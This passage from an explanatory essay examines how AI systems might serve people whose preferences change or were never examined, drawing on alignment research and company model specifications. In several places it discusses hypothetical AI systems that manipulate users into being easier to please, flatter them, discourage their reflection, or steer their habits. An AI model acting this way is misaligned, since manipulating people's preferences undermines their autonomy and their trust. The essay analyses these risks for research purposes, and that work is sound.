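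|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter their development | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
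| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Privileged | One state that somebody has selected | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| Unanimity | Every state the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

*Real-time* and *final* scoring both reward an AI for making people easier to please. Final scoring is more dangerous because it uses only the altered person's judgment, so the AI can raise its score by manipulating Bob even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which can encourage flattery.

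*Initial* scoring can trap people, though it looks safer. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrived, the AI would keep him one and bring him back if he drifted away. Initial scoring can also lead the AI to push people into lives they come to hate, as happens with Derek. Scoring by *natural shifts* lets people develop as they would have without the AI, but it means the AI doesn't help them develop better, and Derek still ends up as an unhappy poet.

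A *myopic* AI can't plan a long campaign of persuasion, but some harmful influence works at once. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, and an AI looking one step ahead would ignore that loss. A myopic AI is also less useful. Relying on a *privileged* state works if someone has picked the right one. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this category, and observe that picking the state requires a moral judgement.

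The two remaining objectives are too cautious. *Constrained real-time* scoring forbids the AI to alter how a person's evaluations develop, which would rule out much of what a good teacher or therapist does. The *unanimity* objective, called ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if no reachable state of the person would prefer that the AI do nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no alternative could improve on for one state without being worse for another. This protects every version of the person, but Kanwal and Tran expect it would often lead to inaction, as it does in both of these examples.

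Another of their examples suggests why no objective gets everything right. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave her exactly the same numbers as Bob, so any objective that gets Diana to exercise also makes Bob a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want to protect Bob and encourage Diana, but nothing in the model distinguishes them.

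Diana's and Bob's endorsements might distinguish their cases. Diana, when tired, may wish that she felt like exercising, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent people's preferences about influence only indirectly, and suggest letting people score the change from one state to another. Those scores would give the AI a reason to nudge Diana but not Bob. This works only if the AI goes by what they thought before it intervened, because Bob may be delighted with his conversion afterward. But an AI that always went by people's earlier attitudes would again lock them into those attitudes.

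Kanwal and Tran reply that influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should limit it instead of trying to eliminate it. They would compare how a person's preferences develop with the AI to how they would develop under some baseline, then cap both the total difference and the difference at any one step. The baseline might be minimal intervention, or a human tutor if the AI is teaching. A slow change that Diana could notice and resist is less worrying than a sudden one. But Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of not intervening is unsuitable when the person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. They also accept that choosing the baseline and caps involves value judgments. As with λ, the designers, not Diana, would choose these settings.

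### Wishes about what other people want

Rosa wants her son Samuel to want to be a doctor. Her wish is a desire about Samuel's desires, so it is neither an endorsement nor a repudiation, because those are attitudes people have toward their own desires. If it counted as an endorsement on Samuel's behalf, anyone with firm opinions about other people would have a say in who those people should be, and the AI would no longer be caring for Samuel on his own terms.

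However, the restriction achieves less than it seems to. Rosa's wish is still a first-order desire, because she wants to bring about a change in Samuel. An AI serving Rosa would therefore count it, and she probably endorses it, since most parents approve of having hopes for their children. The AI would then have a reason to try to change Samuel, and his objections would not count in Rosa's total. Rosa's endorsements can't provide a rule to protect him, so the AI needs a separate one, perhaps that nobody's desires justify changing another person without that person's permission.

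Ignoring every desire about other people's wants would be too strict. Teachers want their pupils to want to read, and Rosa may want Samuel to want to visit her. The AI could help her become better company, which would leave Samuel free to stay away.

Some wishes pass the restriction but still depend on someone else. Leo loves quiet evenings at home and wishes he shared his wife Maya's love of hiking. Maya wishes she shared his love of staying in. Both wishes are second-order desires, but if the AI satisfied both, Leo would want to go hiking and Maya would want to stay home. Kanwal and Tran point out that when people's preferences develop together, an AI can't reduce its task to serving each person separately. It could suggest that Leo and Maya talk to each other first, but if either had confided in it privately, it would also have to decide how much it could reveal.

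### Ways to break a tie

An AI could let the stronger attitude win. This may work for Priya, who can say which of her wishes matters more to her today, unless they are about equal. Comparing attitudes across time is much harder, because nobody experiences a manic refusal and a calm directive together. Carroll and colleagues describe a further problem. Bob in his natural state could exaggerate his dislike of conspiracy theories to make sure that converting him was never the better option. The converted Bob could exaggerate in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. The AI would have to decide how much weight to give each one's reports.

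Going by the most *recent* attitude needs no such conversion, and it respects people like Tobias who outgrow what their community taught them. But it gives the decision to whoever influenced the person last, possibly the AI itself. Supporters of self-binding directives also want protection from this rule. Dworkin's approach suggests a better version, in which the AI follows the last decision the person made while still in charge of their life. The AI must then judge whether the person is still in charge. Dworkin suggested that choices which break radically with a person's earlier values might indicate lost capacity. He was writing about dementia, and an AI that applied this test to everyone could mistake Tobias's change of heart for lost capacity.

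The results of *unanimity* across times depend on what counts as doing nothing, even though the rule appears neutral because it lets no version of the person overrule another. If doing nothing means leaving Margo's pneumonia untreated, treatment needs the consent of the earlier Margo, who refused it, and she dies. If it means continuing ordinary hospital care, including antibiotics, then withholding them needs the consent of the present Margo, who is enjoying her days, and she probably lives. The AI or its designers therefore decide the case when they choose the baseline. They must also decide which versions of a person get a veto. Carroll and colleagues' scheme includes versions that would exist only if the AI created them.

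When the AI is unsure, it is good practice to choose the option that is easiest to reverse. Kanwal and Tran similarly recommend that an AI do more to keep people's options open as it becomes less confident about what they want. This favours letting Priya try a larger project before she joins a larger firm. But the AI has to judge which options are worth preserving, and in the hardest cases nothing is reversible. Margo's death would be permanent, but keeping her alive in a way she had tried to prevent could not be undone either, and nor could a transfusion for the Jehovah's Witness.

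*Leaving the matter to the person* requires the least judgement from the AI when the person can answer. Priya is entitled to decide about the partnership or to leave it undecided. If the person's attitudes change, the AI must still choose when to ask, and its choice may determine the answer. A self-binding directive lets the person make that choice in advance.

The same method could work outside psychiatry. An AI could ask Dana, on an ordinary day, whether it should go by her morning or her evening attitudes, how long a change must last before it counts, and who else it should consult. The survey's respondents identified the main risks, which are that such instructions go out of date and that relatives or professionals influence them. The AI should therefore ask her to review them regularly, and should avoid recommending answers that make its own work easier. Her instructions would not cover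 every case, and some people would decline to write any, but where they did apply, the AI would break the tie by a rule Dana had chosen.

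## When there is no endorsement to follow

Priya had two opposing attitudes toward one desire, but far more often an AI would find that a person has no attitude toward a desire at all. Dana has never considered whether she approves of wanting to be left alone. The same is true of many of her other desires, such as wanting strong tea, a walk home by the canal, or the window open at night. An AI that followed only her endorsements would have no guidance for most of an ordinary day.

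### Where endorsements are missing

An endorsement can be missing for at least four reasons.

*The person has never assessed the desire.* Dana could probably say whether she is glad that she likes strong tea, but she has never had a reason to think about it.

*Nobody has faced the choice.* Suppose the AI learned to adjust people's motives safely, and offered to make Dana a little more patient, less competitive or fonder of her brother. She admires patience, but she has never had to decide exactly how much of it to have. She might give one answer on a quiet morning and another after a quarrel with her brother.

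*The person has lost the capacity to judge their desires, or has not yet gained it.* Margo once had views about how she should live. A baby will probably have such views one day, but they will depend on who raises it.

Some beings never have the capacity to endorse or reject their desires. A cow, one of the creatures Frankfurt called wantons, has no earlier or later self that could do so.

If the AI asks Dana about the tea, she will answer, though she may make up her answer on the spot. Her answer about her motives would be even less reliable, because she has no experience of choosing them. Margo and the baby cannot answer now, and the cow will never be able to.

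### Whether the baby should grow up

During the 2023 exchange with Christiano, Soares asked in passing whether an AI that sets out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby age.

A baby wants milk, warmth and company. It has no wish to become an adult and no attitude toward its own desires, so *e* is 0 for all of them. Suppose an AI could stop the baby from ageing and satisfy all its desires, which have a combined strength of 20 a day. If the baby grew up it would want more, but other people and bad luck would frustrate many of those desires, and the AI could satisfy only 18 a day. An AI that served present wants, adding them up day by day, would keep it a baby. An AI using the filter rule would too, because that rule can only lower the adult's 18.

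The weighting rule might let the baby grow up, but for a bad reason. Suppose λ is 0.5, and the adult endorses desires worth 10 of the 18 points but has no view of the rest. The daily score would be 15 + 8 = 23. The extra points come from the adult's approval, and the AI could score 27 by raising someone who approved of every desire they had.

The fact that nearly all adults are glad they grew up doesn't settle whether an AI should let a baby age. The adult who would be glad exists only if the AI lets the baby age, and a permanent baby would never complain. The check that Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement has the same problem. A permanent baby would look back with no wish for a different course, so an AI that kept it from aging would pass.

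Their limit on influence works better. A baby's preferences change enormously under any normal baseline, so keeping them fixed would be a huge departure from it. But the baseline is hard to choose. A baby dies without help, so the baseline has to be some kind of upbringing, and Kanwal and Tran accept that the right one varies with culture and stage of development. A child who grew up in Tobias's religious community would come to endorse different things from one who grew up next door to a dance hall.

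When Soares and Christiano discussed how humans might treat a young alien species, someone suggested that a helper who feared doing harm could leave the aliens alone. That is good advice for aliens who can look after themselves, but not for a baby, who can't survive without care.

Parents raise a baby without looking for its endorsement. They try to bring up someone who can make up their own mind, and they teach a good deal along the way. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions deliberately shape what people want, and trace the practice to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train desire through habit. An AI could take a modest version of this as its default for children, protecting their growing ability to judge their own desires and fixing as little else as it can. This default would be the AI's judgement, since the baby's attitudes do not support it over any other. Most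 parents would share that judgement, though, and it leaves more for the eventual adult to decide than granting the baby's wishes would.

Nonhuman animals do not come to evaluate their own motives as they mature, so the same default does not work for them. Their wants alone can still give an AI some guidance. A dog may want chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, but it will also want the pain to stop, and an AI that added up the dog's wants over a week would keep the chocolate out of reach. Yet nothing in the dog's attitudes would count against altering it so that it wanted only what was easy to provide. Predicting what the dog would endorse does not help, because the AI would have to imagine a dog that could evaluate its motives, and that animal might have little in common with the real one. The AI would need an account of what is good for dogs, or at least a rule against altering their wants,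 and it would have to get either one from a source other than the dog's attitudes.

### Five defaults for an adult's unjudged desires

When an adult such as Dana has not judged one of her desires, an AI could treat her silence as approval, give the desire less weight, count it in full as it would if it served present wants, predict what she would say, or ask her. The choice can decide what happens to her. With λ at 0.5, her craving adds 4 points to the case for supplying the drug, and her endorsed desire to keep her job adds 7.5 to the case for locking it away. Her unjudged desire to be left alone has a strength of 4, so counting it in full would favor supplying the drug by 8 to 7.5.

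| Default | Contribution of being left alone | Supply the drug | Lock it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as approval | 6 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Count it at full strength | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Count it at half strength | 2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Predict that she would endorse it | 6 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Predict that she would repudiate it | 2 | 6 | 7.5 |

The AI supplies the drug if it counts the unjudged desire at more than 87.5 percent of its strength, and locks the drug away if the percentage is lower. Dana has specified neither this percentage nor λ.

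*Treating silence as approval* is unreliable because people often haven't thought about the desires they would object to. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career just to please her parents and would rather have been a painter. In one version, she becomes frustrated only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself working as a lawyer. Until then, an AI that took her silence for approval would have counted her wish to be a lawyer as endorsed and helped her become a partner.

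This default also gives an AI that maximises the total a reason to discourage reflection, for example by keeping people busy. An unexamined desire of strength 4 already contributes 6, as much as an endorsed desire of the same strength. If the person examines it, its contribution can fall to 2 but can't rise.

*Giving unjudged desires less weight* creates the opposite incentive. The desire starts at 2 and can only gain from its owner's attention, so the AI would have a reason to pester people to approve of whatever it was good at supplying. The discount is partly justified because a desire that someone has examined and kept has passed a test. But people leave many desires unexamined because their worth seems obvious. Few people have asked themselves whether they are glad to want to breathe, or to want their children to be safe. And if an AI had to share its help between a baby and an adult,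 the discount would halve the weight of the baby's hunger.

*Counting them at full strength* is the best of the simple rules for desires like Dana's taste in tea. It requires no guess about her opinions, and if the AI gets her tea wrong, she can say so tomorrow. The rule still gives an AI an incentive to influence her opinion once she forms one, but not to keep her from forming it. It doesn't help when she faces a new kind of choice. Dana has no present want for a particular level of patience, so an AI following her present wants would have no desires to count for or against the offer, and would probably leave her as she is.

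*Predicting what Dana would endorse* is extrapolation again, because she doesn't now have the attitude being predicted. It sounds closer to the spirit of the standard because it still refers to her attitudes. But even to predict what she would endorse this afternoon, a short extrapolation, the AI must choose which question to imagine asking her, what mood to assume she is in, and how long she gets to think.

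Some choices would remain even with better data. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 formal result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer can't learn both an agent's preferences and its level of rationality from behaviour without making normative assumptions. Somebody who spends every Sunday in bed may love lying in, or may want to get up and keep failing. An AI using this behaviour to predict what the person would think of their Sundays would first have to decide which was true.

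### When asking creates the answer

The remaining default is to ask, which is the obvious thing to do for most matters of any importance, but it assumes that Dana has an answer to give. Brown and Kanwal and Tran both draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference when asked for it, so their answer can depend on how they are asked. In the best-known demonstrations, many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet set a higher selling price on the one they turned down. If they had a settled ranking of the bets, both methods should have revealed it.

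The wording of a question also affects preferences. Kanwal and Tran mention Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities are identical. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference is itself an intervention in how the preference forms.

Slovic's finding covers only some preferences. Dana hated her craving long before any AI asked about it, and rewording the question is unlikely to make her love it. Desires a person has not judged are much easier to influence. According to research that Kanwal and Tran review, people can come to value an option more highly after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. So the AI's question would most influence the desires about which Dana had least to report.

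People may even adopt answers that they never gave. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes an experiment in which Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg recorded participants' views and then secretly altered the records. Participants often changed their views to match the false record. An AI that remembers past conversations could do this to Dana by accident. If it wrongly noted in March that she was glad to be competitive, and reminded her of it in June, she might agree and go on agreeing.

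An endorsement that a question helped to create is still a real attitude. Brown accepts that the lawyer in a sense constructed her desire to paint after talking to her colleague, but does not think this makes it any less hers. In Brown's view, how well people construct such desires depends on how well they understand themselves, including which surroundings suit them and what sort of challenge they enjoy. Other people can help, as in Brown's example of a mother who asks her brash son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month.

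Suppose an AI had instead asked the lawyer, "Would you like to enjoy your work more?" She might well have said yes, and with some adjustment to her motives she could have become a contented lawyer who was glad of the change. The colleague's question leads her to painting, and she would sincerely endorse either outcome once she had it. Before anyone speaks to her, she has no endorsement that favours one question over the other, so the AI has to choose between them on some other ground.

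The AI can at least ask Dana in two ways that nudge her toward opposite answers, and act only if her answer stays the same. It could also accept "I've never thought about it" as a complete answer. When the decision can wait, leaving her without an opinion does very little harm, and asking her to review her taste in tea would be a nuisance.

### Telling welcome change from manipulation

The gaps also create problems for a promising account of manipulation. Besides the penalty on preference shifts that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues suggested, researchers have proposed other technical remedies for recommender systems. In one, the system chooses content according to the preferences a user would have had without it. Another prevents the algorithm from changing the user's preferences as a means to its goal.

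Ashton and Franklin object that all of these classify changes by their cause. People are glad of some changes a recommender causes. Someone may be delighted that a playlist taught them to love opera, and a system that avoided every such effect would let them down. Ashton and Franklin argue that only the user's meta-preferences can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome or manipulative ones.

They sort attitudes into four types. A person may be sorry to enjoy something (a "guilty pleasure") or glad to enjoy it (a "righteous pleasure"). A person may also be sorry to dislike something, such as exercise (a "guilty hatred"), or glad to dislike it (a "righteous hatred"). Someone who has no view about their own like or dislike fits none of the four types, so the test gives no result for them.

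Suppose Omar has never considered whether he wants to love jazz. Kanwal and Tran write that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a single weekend, and this happens to Omar. He would have been indifferent to the prospect beforehand, so his earlier attitude does not count against the change. By Monday he is thrilled, but his enthusiasm is part of what changed.

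Ashton and Franklin have a partial answer, because they also recognise preferences about how one's preferences change. Omar may have no opinion about jazz but a firm one about being steered. He might mind if the system had picked jazz because jazz fans are easy to keep watching, but not if a friend had sent him a record. This general attitude can cover many desires he has never examined, including ones he doesn't have yet, and may be the most useful thing an AI could learn about him. The AI would still have to ask, and some people will have no opinion about how their preferences change either.

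In the same paper, Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender tell people what it believes about them. If it has concluded that a user likes musicals from the 1970s, the user can say whether that is right, and the system can treat a wrong guess as an anomaly. This works well for people who know their own taste, but for those who don't, it looks uncomfortably like the experiment with the falsified records, in which people accepted a mistaken account of themselves. It would be safer to show users the films that led to the guess and let them draw the conclusion.

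They also report that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what a person wants to eat but not their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that too. This stability is a reason to trust attitudes that people already have, but it doesn't protect an attitude that is still forming, which a single weekend may be enough to settle.

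### Governing how preferences form

Because Kanwal and Tran think an AI cannot avoid influencing what people want, they make the formation of preferences the main object of alignment.

Their model moves in steps, each with a state of the world, of the person's preferences and of the person's beliefs. At each step, the AI acts within an "interaction structure", which is the way it presents information, frames options and asks for input. The three states, the AI's action and the interaction structure together determine the probabilities of the next three states. In this model, asking Dana about her competitiveness may change her, and so may framing the question as a choice between two options. Designers and institutions set the interaction structure, so Kanwal and Tran keep it separate from the AI's actions. They want people to be able to tell which of the two caused a change.

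The AI then tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole sequence of steps, within five constraints: inner coherence, reflective endorsement, limited influence, keeping options open, and what Kanwal and Tran call epistemic integrity. This last constraint means that when a person's preferences depend on factual beliefs, the AI must not make those beliefs less accurate, and it may correct them where the evidence is good. Kanwal and Tran apply this only to factual mistakes, not to moral disagreements.

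Several of the constraints are useful because they apply even when there is no endorsement to follow. When the AI offers to make Dana more patient, epistemic integrity forbids it to mislead her about the effects, and the limit on influence rules out a large change overnight. Under the constraint on options, the AI should favour a change she could undo, since it has little idea what she wants. None of these constraints requires her to have had a view about her patience beforehand. Given a sensible baseline, the same constraints would also stop the AI from keeping the baby a baby.

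They achieve this by relying less on the person. Kanwal and Tran call their constraints "meta-preferences", but they are rules that restrict the AI, and they apply to Dana whether or not she shares them. She might want to change a lot quickly, as people sometimes do after a bereavement or a religious conversion, and the cap would hold her back. The AI's goal within the constraints has also shifted to the person's true well-being, which includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as satisfied preferences. An AI with that goal could care for Dana well, but not entirely on her own terms.

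Kanwal and Tran say their constraints are not uniquely correct. Their paper is a theoretical sketch, so there is no evidence yet on whether anyone could build such a system or whether people would like living with it. Still, one of their recommendations would be easy to adopt. They think the demands on a system should grow with its influence, so one with slight, passing effects can use a simple picture of what people want. For example, an AI could go by Dana's present wants when making her tea, but would need far more care before becoming her daily companion.

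A more radical response is to doubt that preferences are the right basis for the standard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality consists in satisfying them as fully as possible, and that AI systems should align with them. Someone who accepts their challenge can say that it matters whether a baby grows up even though the baby has no preference about it. Endorsements are preferences too, so a standard that relies on them alone is open to the same challenge.

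### What AI companies ask of their models

AI companies have already had to write instructions for models that help people who have not examined their desires. Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses more than one standard for reliance on the model. One is what a person "would endorse on reflection," which is hypothetical. Another is a desire to improve that the person has actually expressed. A third applies when Claude "can reasonably infer" that dependence isn't in someone's interest, and it requires neither actual nor hypothetical endorsement. In Anthropic's example, a person relies on Claude for emotional support, and Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

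The constitution does not specify what reflection involves, such as how much time or information the person would have. This hardly matters for someone who wants a piece of code and no lesson, because nearly any amount of reflection would give the same result. It matters more for a widower who talks to Claude every evening and has never asked himself whether he should. After an hour's thought he might be grateful for the company, but after a year's he might wish he had called his sister, so Claude has to decide which amount of thought counts as reflection.

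Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to attend to "background desiderata", standards that people might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. For example, a programmer probably wants Claude to keep using the language the code is already in. Claude may act on such a want without checking whether the person endorses having it, which is sensible for programming languages. But the constitution also tells Claude not to assume too much about what people "really" want, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

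For a person's longer-term well-being, the constitution directs Claude to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life. What people have learned about friendship, flattery and growth can stand in for the missing endorsement. It is a reasonable source, and much better than a guess about the widower's ideal self, but it is other people's wisdom. Anthropic presents relying on it as a way to avoid paternalism. It is less paternalistic than having Claude impose its own view, but someone who lives very differently from most people, such as a hermit, might still find it paternalistic.

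OpenAI published a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. The Spec's five underlying values are now faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences.

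Intentions and preferences are attitudes people already have, so OpenAI's language here is closer to present wants than Anthropic's talk of reflection is. It does not separate desires people approve of from desires they would rather lose. OpenAI also speaks of helping people pursue "what matters to them", which could mean what they care about now or what they would care about after thinking it over. Human agency is a different value. Newsroom America reports that it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model can do that for someone with no view of their own desires, much as a good parent does for a child.

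It is uncertain how much the new text will help with hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that several considerations already support the answers in many of the added examples, so these examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Unjudged desires often create such cases because there is the usual evidence of what someone wants, but no evidence of what they think about wanting it.

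Companies can no longer rely on a user's request to decide what a personal agent should do, because these agents already act without one. The agents that OpenAI released in 2026, for example, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through the accounts a user has connected. An agent might notice that Omar buys wine most Fridays and start ordering it for him. Omar has never considered whether he wants to be someone who drinks every Friday, and he no longer has the weekly trip to the shop as a small occasion to consider it. As Franklin and colleagues point out, behaviour often precedes a preference and produces it. The agent could have asked Omar before the first order. If someone asks him later whether he is glad of his Friday wine, the agent may already have helped to make him so.
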